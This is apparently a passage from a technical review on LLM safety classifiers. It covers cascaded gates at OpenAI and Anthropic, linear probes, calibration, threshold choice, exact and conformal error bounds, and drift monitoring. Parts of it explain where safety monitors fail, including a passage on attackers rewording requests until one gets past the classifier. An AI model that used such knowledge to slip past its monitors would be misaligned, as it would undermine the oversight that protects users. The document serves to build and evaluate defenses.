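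A service could therefore start answering, check the partial response, and stop if it turns harmful. The user might see some harmful text before the stop, unless the service holds back the first part until the first check. Mishra and colleagues did not run this kind of monitor end to end, so its false positive rate is unknown. Each check is another chance to interrupt a harmless answer. ResponseGuard, which checked after every sentence, interrupted 28.5% of harmless answers.

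### OpenAI's gates

OpenAI uses small classifiers as gates for subjects such as biology and self-harm. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes them as "small, fast, and high-recall classifiers" similar to those in OpenAI's moderation service. They pick out content on these subjects, and a larger model called Safety Reasoner then judges it against a detailed policy. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card describes a two-tiered system of this kind that covers all the agent's traffic.

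OpenAI's gates have an easier task than the second stage. The first gate detects whether a text is about biology, not whether it is dangerous. A student's biology homework question is harmless, but the gate is correct to pass it to the second stage. High recall is also easier to reach when detecting a topic, because a harmful request about a virus is usually still recognizable as biology. But the gate's score estimates the probability that a text is about biology, so even a perfectly calibrated score would not give the probability of harm.

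The drawback is that the second stage has to process every harmless text on the topic. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computation in some recent launches. Safety Reasoner sometimes runs in the background so that users do not have to wait for it. The announcement does not report the recall of the small classifiers.

### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic has published more about its costs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes four designs that protect Anthropic's models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

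| Design | Computation, relative to the first row | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small language model first | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a linear probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% |

In the first cascade, the gate was a language model that cost about a third as much to run as the second stage, and it passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second stage on everything costs 1, the cascade costs 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, and the gate accounts for 77% of that. A cheaper gate would therefore save much more than a gate that passes on less. (The drop from 150% to 27.8% in the table is larger than the cascade alone would explain, because newer and more efficient models cut the cost of the second stage by a factor of three.)

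The final design uses a linear probe as the gate. The probe is a classification head that takes as input the activations the protected model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no compute. It passed on about 5.5% of traffic. If the gate's compute is treated as zero, the same arithmetic gives a total compute of 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43, which agrees with the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

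In a one-month trial on production traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. A million prompts would lead to 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals. If the probe's flags had led directly to refusals, the system would have refused 110 times as many queries.

The refusal rate is weak evidence of how much harm the gate misses. Measuring the gate's recall on real traffic would require labels for some of the 94.5% of exchanges that it did not pass on.

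Cunningham and colleagues also trained an earlier version of the probe by distillation, using soft labels from a larger classifier. It caught harm about as well as it did when trained on hard labels from their own data pipeline. They did not compare the calibration of the two versions.

They use the word "calibrated" for something else, namely a threshold at which the classifier flags a chosen share of conversations, such as 0.1%. Such a threshold does not require the scores to be probabilities. The second stage of the final design is more sensitive to the scale of the scores, because it combines two logits:

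final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

Suppose the probe gives an exchange a logit of 2 and the classifier gives it −1. With weights of 0.55 and 0.45, the final logit is 1.1 − 0.45 = 0.65. If the classifier's logits were three times as large, the final logit would be 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, and with a threshold of 0 the decision would change. Each model would keep the same AUROC, but the combination would rank exchanges differently. When two scores are added, their scales must be compatible, which the developer can achieve by calibrating both scores or by choosing the weights on labeled data.

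### When confidence is enough for routing

Some cascades route by confidence instead of by harm. The first model keeps the texts it is sure about, whether it considers them harmful or harmless, and sends the doubtful ones to a second model. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best possible rule for such a cascade. It sends a text to the second model when

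P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c

where c is the cost of running the second model, measured in errors. Routing by the first model's confidence ignores the first term. It works equally well if sorting texts by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as sorting them by the difference between the two models. This is the case, for instance, when the second model is equally reliable on every text.

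Using the first model's confidence to decide which texts to send to a second model fails when the second model is not much help on the hardest texts. Suppose the first model has a 55% chance of being right about one text and a 60% chance about another. A confidence rule would send the first text. But if reviewers disagree about that text, the second model may also have only a 55% chance of being right about it, while it has a 95% chance on the other. Sending the first text would then gain nothing, while sending the second would gain 35 percentage points. Jitkrittum and colleagues identify such noisy labels as one cause of failure, along with second models that are good only at certain inputs and data that differs from the training set.

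Where that condition holds, an operator who sends the least confident 10% of texts to a second model only needs the guard to rank texts correctly by confidence, which is different from ranking them by harm score. Suppose a guard ranks texts perfectly by risk, but all its logits are too low by 2. A text with a 50% risk gets a score of 0.12, which implies 88% confidence that it is harmless, so the guard keeps it. A text with an 88% risk gets a score of 0.5 and goes to the second model, although it was the clearer case. The error in the logits causes the wrong texts to be sent without changing the guard's AUROC.

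Overconfidence alone does not cause this problem. Multiplying all logits by four makes every score more extreme, but the texts closest to 0.5 remain the closest. Routing the least confident share of texts therefore selects the same texts when the temperature is wrong, but not when the logits are shifted. A gate with a single threshold on the harm score tolerates both errors because it uses only the order of the scores.

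A fixed confidence threshold is more fragile. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tests a cascade that passes a text on to its next stage if the score falls within a set margin of the decision threshold. For four of the five kinds of content, the classifier was well calibrated around a threshold of 0.5, and widening the margin from 0.05 to 0.15 barely changed F1. For toxic content, the best threshold was 0.15, so a margin of 0.15 covered scores from 0 to 0.30. Most harmless texts score in that range, so the cascade passed on most of its traffic.

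A small change in the threshold can also send many more inputs to the second model. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) pairs a 147-million-parameter classifier with an 8-billion-parameter guard. When the classifier had to be 95% confident to decide alone, 43% of prompts and 35% of responses went to the large guard, and the cascade had an F1 of 77.4% on prompts and 65.0% on responses. Raising the requirement to 99% sent 62% of prompts and 58% of responses to the large guard, and increased F1 to 81.1% and 70.2%.

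### SafeRoute

A router can also learn which texts the second model would get right. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, February 2025), which shares several researchers with HarmAug, tested this idea with two versions of Llama Guard 3. The small guard was the 1-billion-parameter version, which the paper describes as distilled, and the large guard was the 8-billion-parameter version.

On the responses in WildGuardMix, the small guard had an F1 of 0.670 and the large one 0.709. An ideal router, which calls the large guard only when the small one is wrong and the large one is right, would reach 0.815 while using the large guard on 5.3% of texts. It would beat the large guard alone because the small one is sometimes right where the large one is wrong.

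To approximate this, the researchers ran both guards on labeled training texts and marked the ones that only the large guard got right. They then trained a small network to recognize such texts from the small guard's internal activations. The alternative was to use the large guard whenever the entropy of the small guard's score was above 0.5:

entropy = −s × log₂ s − (1 − s) × log₂(1 − s)

This sends every text with a score between about 0.11 and 0.89 to the large guard. The next table uses the results the researchers published after fixing an error in how they formatted the small guard's inputs. Routing F1 measures how well a method picks out the texts that only the large guard gets right. The first two columns are averages over six benchmarks.

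| Method | Routing F1 | F1 on harmful content | Seconds to classify ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small guard only | – | 0.672 | 33 |
| Large guard only | – | 0.750 | 149 |
| Entropy | 0.346 | 0.739 | 94 |
| Entropy after temperature scaling | 0.259 | 0.750 | 123 |
| Trained router | 0.505 | 0.755 | 75 |

The trained router was slightly more accurate than the large guard alone and used the large guard for only 19.7% of texts. The router also had the best routing F1 on all six benchmarks, four of which came from datasets it wasn't trained on. It again had the best routing F1 on every benchmark when the researchers replaced the large guard with IBM's Granite Guardian.

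Temperature scaling made the routing worse because the threshold stayed the same after the scores were rescaled. Scaling pulled scores toward 0.5, which put more of them between 0.11 and 0.89, so the large guard ran more often. But scaling keeps the order of the entropies, so both methods would have sent exactly the same texts to the large guard if they had sent the same number. The comparison is therefore not evidence that calibration is harmful.

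Lee and colleagues give a more basic reason for the router's advantage. Even when a small guard is perfectly calibrated, its confidence score measures only how likely it is to be wrong. The score doesn't show whether the large guard would do better, which is the missing term in the rule of Jitkrittum and colleagues.

However, the trained router raised F1 on the WildGuardMix prompts by improving precision, from 82.4% with the small guard to 92.6%. It caught 68.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 69.0% for the small guard and 65.3% for the large guard. An operator mainly concerned with missed harm would therefore gain nothing on those prompts by replacing the small guard with this cascade.

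### SafeLens

Routing by confidence worked better in *SafeLens* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, May 2026), which sorts videos into six kinds of harm and a safe category. *SafeLens* first runs a fast probe on the activations of a 2-billion-parameter model, which takes about 0.04 seconds per video. If the probe's confidence is at least 0.9, its classification is final. Otherwise, the same model writes out its reasoning before classifying the video, which takes about 5 seconds.

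The researchers chose this threshold after measuring the probe's accuracy on 644 labeled videos.

| Confidence threshold | Videos the probe decides | Accuracy on those videos |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96.9% | 85.7% |
| 0.6 | 92.6% | 87.1% |
| 0.7 | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| 0.8 | 79.5% | 91.2% |
| 0.9 | 67.4% | 94.9% |

The probe was also fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.054, and Nahin and colleagues use this to justify the threshold. But the table would have been enough to choose it, because it gives the actual accuracy at each setting. An operator could choose a threshold the same way for a badly calibrated probe, as long as its more confident verdicts were more often right. Good calibration would be more useful on new, unlabeled videos, where the operator has only the probe's confidence to go by.

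The 94.9% figure may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers used the same 644 videos to decide which training data to keep. It also counts labeling a violent video as safe the same as confusing two kinds of harm, so it does not show how many harmful videos the probe lets through.

On a separate set of 535 AI-generated videos, the full cascade matched the slow stage's average accuracy over the seven categories, 76.7%, in about a third of the time. The probe alone reached 73.1%. However, the slow stage recognized 78.4% of the safe videos, compared with 87.6% for the probe, so sending a safe video to the second stage made a false alarm more likely.

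## How should the threshold be chosen?

If a classifier's scores are calibrated, an operator can calculate the threshold from how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the classifier only ranks texts well, the operator can instead label a set of texts and pick the threshold that meets a target for recall or false positives. This second method works with any score, so it suits most current guards. But the labeled texts must resemble the traffic, and a strict target can require thousands of them.

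### The least-cost threshold

Suppose a text has a probability p of being harmful, a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F. Allowing the text has an expected cost of p × M, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Flagging is cheaper when p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is k times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1 / (1 + k), a rule that *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits to Elkan. For example, if a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 0.01. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives an example where a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, so the threshold is 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

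The rule is slightly different for a gate, because the second check costs the same for harmful and harmless texts. If that check has cost c and recall r, the gate should forward a text when p × r × M > c (this ignores the second check's false alarms). With c = 1, r = 0.9 and M = 1,000, it should forward every text with a risk above about 0.11%.

These thresholds work only if the scores are true probabilities. With a threshold of 0.01, classifier A from the first section flags all six groups of prompts, which is correct when a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Classifier B ranks the groups in the same order but lets two through, including the lock-picking questions, a fifth of which are harmful. B needs a threshold of about 0.00000001 to flag the same groups as A. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026)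 warns that fixed cost thresholds do not guarantee error rates when scores are poorly calibrated.

The scores must also be calibrated for the base rate of harm in the traffic being classified. If a classifier is calibrated on data in which half the examples are harmful, a 1% risk in the imaginary traffic corresponds to a score of about 0.91.

The relative severity of the two kinds of error is often harder to determine than the probabilities. Few operators can say how many blocked homework questions are as bad as one answered request for a weapon. This ratio also differs between kinds of harm, so a service that uses this rule may need a separate threshold for each category.

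### A cut-off from labeled texts

The second method uses only sorting and counting. To limit false positives to 1%, the operator scores 10,000 harmless texts and sets the threshold at the 101st highest score, so that at most 100 texts score above it. To reach a recall of 98%, the operator scores 1,000 harmful texts and sets the threshold just below the 980th highest score. No step uses the score as a probability. Any strictly increasing change to the scores changes the threshold's value but not which texts the classifier flags.

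An operator who knows the costs can use them here too, by trying many thresholds on labeled data and keeping the cheapest. The average cost per text is

cost = M × π × (1 − recall) + F × (1 − π) × false positive rate

The base rate π must come from the traffic, not from the labeled set.

When scores are saturated, very different thresholds can flag the same texts. In the comparison with ResponseGuard, 99.8% of the reasoning guard's scores were 0 or 1, so moving the threshold from 0.01 to 0.99 would change the decision on at most 0.2% of texts. An operator who raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 to reduce false alarms would see almost no change.

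*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with language models' estimates of how likely an email is to be phishing or spam. Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 different values, with none between 0.3 and 0.7, so every threshold in that range flags the same emails. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression did not change any results.

The researchers aimed for a false positive rate of 1% on 1,705 legitimate emails, but Claude then flagged 4.0% of those in the test set. Chance is very unlikely to produce such a large gap. More likely, the threshold fell on a value shared by many emails, and the software flagged all of them.

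Operators can avoid misleading error rates by counting errors with the exact rule they will use to flag items. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) describes software that instead estimated a false positive rate by interpolating between thresholds. The software reported 50% for a simple classifier that had flagged 23 of 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%.

### Why 0.5 and the best F1 are poor defaults

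A threshold of 0.5 produces different error rates in different models. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, found that ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B had their highest F1 at a threshold of around 0.1. Across Talukder and Haque's six assistance gates, the threshold that gave a 2% false alarm rate ranged from 0.205 to 0.725. In the worst case, using another gate's threshold lowered a gate's F1 by 28 points.

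Choosing the threshold with the highest F1 adapts to the model, but it also has a problem. F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × harmful texts flagged / (all harmful texts + all texts flagged)

Flagging one more text with risk p adds 2p on average to the numerator of F1 and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, for calibrated scores, the best threshold is half the highest achievable F1. Since F1 is at most 1, this threshold is never above 0.5, even if false alarms are far worse than misses.

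The F1 threshold also depends on the other texts in the set. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, maximizing F1 means flagging a text with a 10% risk if it is the riskiest in its batch, but not if all the others have a risk of 50%. If a classifier gives every text the same score, flagging everything maximizes F1, which on the imaginary traffic would mean a million flags for 1,000 harmful prompts.

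A change in the base rate can reverse the choice between two thresholds, as this invented example shows.

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | F1 if 50% are harmful | F1 if 0.1% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 10% | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| High | 60% | 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.46 |

An operator who tuned the threshold for F1 on a balanced benchmark would choose the low one, which raises 99,900 false alarms on the imaginary traffic. The low threshold catches 350 more harmful prompts than the high one but raises 98,901 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a miss is worse than about 283 false alarms. F1 does not account for how much worse a miss is than a false alarm at either base rate.

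*FlexGuard* (2026), a guard that scores risk from 0 to 100, offers two ways to set its threshold. One uses fixed values of 20, 40 and 60 for strict, moderate and loose policies. The other picks the threshold that maximizes a metric, F1 by default, on a small labeled set. The fixed values need no labels but do not guarantee any particular recall. The second option would be more useful with a target for recall or false positives instead of F1.

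### Fourteen guards at their default settings

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, May 2026) shows how much the default matters. It reports results for 14 open guards on 79,331 prompts, 54.7% of them unsafe. The table shows six of the guards and lists Qwen Guard twice. The false positive rates are calculated from the published recall and precision.

| Guard | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
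|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 84.0% | 68.8% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 77.3% | 74.9% | 31% |
| WildGuard 7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 33% |
| Qwen Guard 4B, "controversial" counted as safe | 46.8% | 89.1% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 12B | 33.3% | 78.5% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard 20B | 24.9% | 80.7% | 7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 15.8% | 65.4% | 10% |

Qwen Guard had the best recall but still missed 16% of the unsafe prompts, while GPT-OSS Safeguard missed 75%. MetaHateBERT missed 84%, but it is a hate speech classifier and most of the test was about other harms. At these settings, none of the 14 models caught enough unsafe prompts to be a good gate. Qwen Guard would also be unusable as a detector, because it flagged almost half of the safe prompts.

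Harsh and colleagues conclude that guards with high precision can be dangerously conservative. Part of the difference between guards comes from their thresholds. Counting Qwen Guard's "controversial" verdict as safe instead of unsafe would move it from first place to tenth. But thresholds don't explain the whole difference, because when both guards had a false positive rate of about 7%, Qwen Guard caught 47% of the unsafe prompts and GPT-OSS Safeguard caught only 25%.

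The labels are another reason for caution, because about 85% of the prompts come from a dataset that labels a prompt unsafe when its automatic toxicity score is above 0.5. A guard that defines harm differently will look worse than it is. The researchers repeated the test with toxicity cut-offs from 0.3 to 0.7, but this changed the labels, not the guards' own thresholds.

### How many labeled texts are enough?

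Suppose a gate misses 1% of harmful texts. The chance that it makes no mistake on n harmful examples is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% at n = 299. An operator who tests 299 harmful examples and sees no miss can therefore say with 95% confidence that the gate misses less than 1%. For a limit e on the error rate, the number needed is

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e), or roughly 3 / e

To show that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, a detector must get through 2,995 harmless examples without a false alarm.

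A test that shows a few errors can still be useful, but it needs more examples. If a test of n texts shows k errors, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) upper bound is the error rate at which the chance of seeing k or fewer errors is 5%. The next table gives the number of examples needed to bring this bound down to each limit.

| Errors in the test | Harmful examples for a miss rate of 1% | Harmless examples for a false positive rate of 0.1% |
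|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 628 | 6,294 |
| 5 | 1,049 | 10,511 |

Harmless texts are easy to collect, but finding 299 harmful ones in the imaginary traffic would take a random sample of about 299,000 prompts. Most operators will have to gather harmful examples from reports, earlier flags or deliberate attacks, and the bound then applies only to harmful texts of that kind. Examples that the classifier flagged are especially misleading because they leave out the harmful texts it missed.

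Many benchmarks are too small to check whether a threshold meets a strict false positive target. Even if a classifier flagged none of the 600 harmless prompts used by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, that would only show that its false positive rate is below about 0.5%.

### Exact bounds and conformal thresholds

The operator can also use the exact bound to set the threshold. With 473 harmful texts, the operator can place the threshold just below the second-lowest score, so that the gate misses one of them. From the table, the operator then has 95% confidence that the gate will miss at most 1% of new harmful texts from the same source. The same texts can serve for both choosing the threshold and getting the guarantee, because recall never increases as the threshold rises.

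*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) uses this method outside harm detection, for gates that save computation by stopping an AI agent early when it seems likely to fail its task. Recall here means the share of eventually successful attempts that the gates don't stop. A probe scores the agent in each of the first six rounds, and each round has its own threshold, the strictest one at which the exact bound still guarantees the required recall.

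The guarantee is harder to make with several gates in a row. Two gates that each pass 98% of successful attempts will together pass 98% if they stop the same ones, but only 96% if they stop different ones. Ruan and colleagues therefore tried 46,656 combinations of recall targets on separate data and kept the one that saved the most computation while meeting the overall target with a margin of two percentage points. They recommend freezing the chosen gates and testing them once on new data to get a formal guarantee. With 114 successful attempts, such a test can guarantee a recall of at most 97.4%. Guaranteeing 98% requires 149 successful attempts, and 99% requires 299.

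The gates' recall stayed close to the target in all 24 configurations. With a target of 90%, the best configuration saved 60% of the generated text. When there were too few examples to support a target, the gates stopped nothing, which for a safety gate would mean forwarding everything to the second check.

Conformal thresholds give a weaker guarantee but allow the classifier to flag more. Bista and colleagues compare each new text with n harmless texts and compute

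p-value = (1 + number of harmless texts that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose a new text is flagged if its p-value is at most 1%. If the text is harmless and comes from the same source as the harmless texts it is ranked against, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The p-value is not the probability that the text is harmless.

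This guarantee holds on average over the sets of harmless texts the operator might have collected. With 999 harmless texts, the conformal threshold lets the classifier flag nine of them. For almost half of such sets, the true false positive rate will be above 1%. The exact bound allows only four flags, which keeps the risk of exceeding 1% below 5%.

*LEC* (Wang, Aniri and colleagues, 2026) describes high-confidence bounds as too conservative. Its method, which uses an average guarantee, accepted 9% more correct answers on a set of trivia questions than methods based on such bounds. An average guarantee is reasonable for an operator who sets many thresholds or resets one often. The exact bound is safer for an operator who sets one threshold and keeps it for a year, because there are no other thresholds to average over.

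Neither method can fix a poor ranking or break ties. Bista and colleagues used conformal thresholds to reduce Claude's false positive rate from 4.0% to 0.8%, and its recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. GPT-4o returned only ten different scores, and its recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. In a separate test where GPT-4o's answers could vary, averaging three answers per email instead of using one raised the number of different scores from 33 to 105 and recall from 28.5% to 73.2%, with almost the same false positive rate.

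### Does the guarantee need calibrated scores?

In *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, Uddin, Khider and Bauer (March 2026) studied a gate that decides when a simple model can replace one that takes more compute. They argue that a threshold set with exact bounds is valid for any score, however badly calibrated, because the bound depends only on counted errors. At one setting, recalibrating the gate reduced its expected calibration error from 0.184 to 0.060 but changed the share of cases sent to the simple model by only 2.5 percentage points, and the quality of the ranking mattered much more.

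According to Uddin and colleagues, calibration affects how stable the threshold is. An overconfident gate needs an extreme threshold, where small changes in the data can have large effects. For example, classifier B needs a threshold of 0.99985 to match classifier A's decisions at a threshold of 0.9, and rounding B's threshold to three decimals would make it 1. Setting the threshold on the logit avoids most of this problem.

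In theory, their own procedure should exceed the target error rate in at most 10% of cases. With a target of 10%, it did so in 7 of 34 cases (21%). They attribute this to small samples. Another likely cause is that the procedure starts with the most permissive threshold and takes the first one that passes, so each threshold it tries is another chance to pass by luck. A valid test of this kind starts with the strictest threshold and stops at the first failure. The problem does not affect a single threshold fixed in advance and tested on new data.

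A developer who wants to compare many options on the same data can instead make each test stricter. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) fixed 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size for an image classifier before looking at the calibration labels, and divided the allowed 5% risk of a wrong guarantee among them. Showing an error rate below 5% then takes 171 accepted images without a mistake, instead of the 59 needed for a single test. With 250 calibration images, two of the five scores could not meet the target at any threshold and were reported as "not certified".

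### How a good threshold goes wrong

The labeled set may lack one kind of text. For example, the development set used by da Cruz Filho and colleagues had no harmless prompts.

A less obvious error is that measuring recall against the teacher's labels can overstate it, because the harmful texts that the teacher missed aren't counted. Suppose a developer labels texts with Llama Guard 3, which caught 73.6% of the harmful prompts in the same study, and sets a student's threshold for 98% recall on those labels. If the student misses everything that its teacher misses, its true recall is only about 72%. Labeling more texts with the teacher would reduce the random error in the estimate but wouldn't correct this overstatement.

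Even with correct labels, a threshold may not suit new traffic. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set the thresholds of several monitors to flag 1% of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. On LMSYS-Chat, another such collection, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. Thresholds that flagged 1% of LMSYS-Chat flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of WildChat. False positive rates can differ much more on specialized subjects. Sharma and colleagues (2025) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* that Anthropic's classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general knowledge test, but 26% of those in a harder test.

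The main risk from users who adapt to the classifier is lower recall. An attacker can reword a request until it gets through, and a guarantee based on last month's attacks doesn't cover the new wording. If each rewording had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried 100 of them would have a 63% chance of at least one success. A false positive target is more robust, because attackers don't change what ordinary users write, but it doesn't measure how many attacks the classifier still catches.

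A model update can invalidate a threshold, and the provider of a hosted classifier may not announce the update. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, proposes that providers convert every score to a false positive rate, so that a threshold set at a given score always flags the same share of harmless texts. In a test at Cisco, the actual rates were within 2.3% of the stated ones for rates between 0.1% and 10%, so a stated rate of 1% meant an actual rate between 0.98% and 1.02%. Customers could keep their thresholds after an update, though recall could still change.

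### What to log and when to set the threshold again

For every request, an operator should log the logit in float32, the category, the threshold, the decision, and the versions of the model and its instructions. The operator can then use the logits to test a new threshold on old traffic without rerunning the classifier. Results of second checks and user appeals are also useful because they provide labels for some of the flagged texts.

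The share of flagged traffic is the easiest warning sign to monitor. A detector that flags 0.1% of a million daily prompts raises about 1,000 flags, and chance alone rarely moves that count by more than 100. A larger change means the traffic or the classifier has changed, but it doesn't show which.

Operators can learn more by comparing the full distribution of scores with that of an earlier period. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), this method detected all 100 simulated attack campaigns, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 30% on ordinary streams. Operators should also compare each category separately. In *DriftGuard* (2026), the overall distribution of toxicity scores shifted too little to trigger an alarm, but a separate monitor for attacks on identity groups triggered one.

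Misses are much harder to monitor. If a gate misses 20 of the 1,000 harmful prompts in the imaginary traffic, a random sample of 10,000 prompts that it let through will contain on average about 0.2 of them. Running the second check on a random share of this traffic is cheaper than human review, but it finds only what the second check can recognize, so regular tests with new attacks are also necessary.

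The operator should set the threshold again after any change to the model, its instructions, the number format or the policy, and when monitoring shows that the traffic has changed. Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the new classifier, then computing the threshold from its scores on at least 1,000 fresh harmless texts. A gate also needs fresh harmful examples, because its threshold is set to meet a recall target.

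*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) proposes running a small fixed set of texts through both versions of a model before switching, to see whether the update has changed the scores. The first check is whether the new scores still vary, because 93% of one model's scores in the study had the same value. No threshold can separate texts with tied scores, so the operator of such a model needs a different model or a different way of reading its score.
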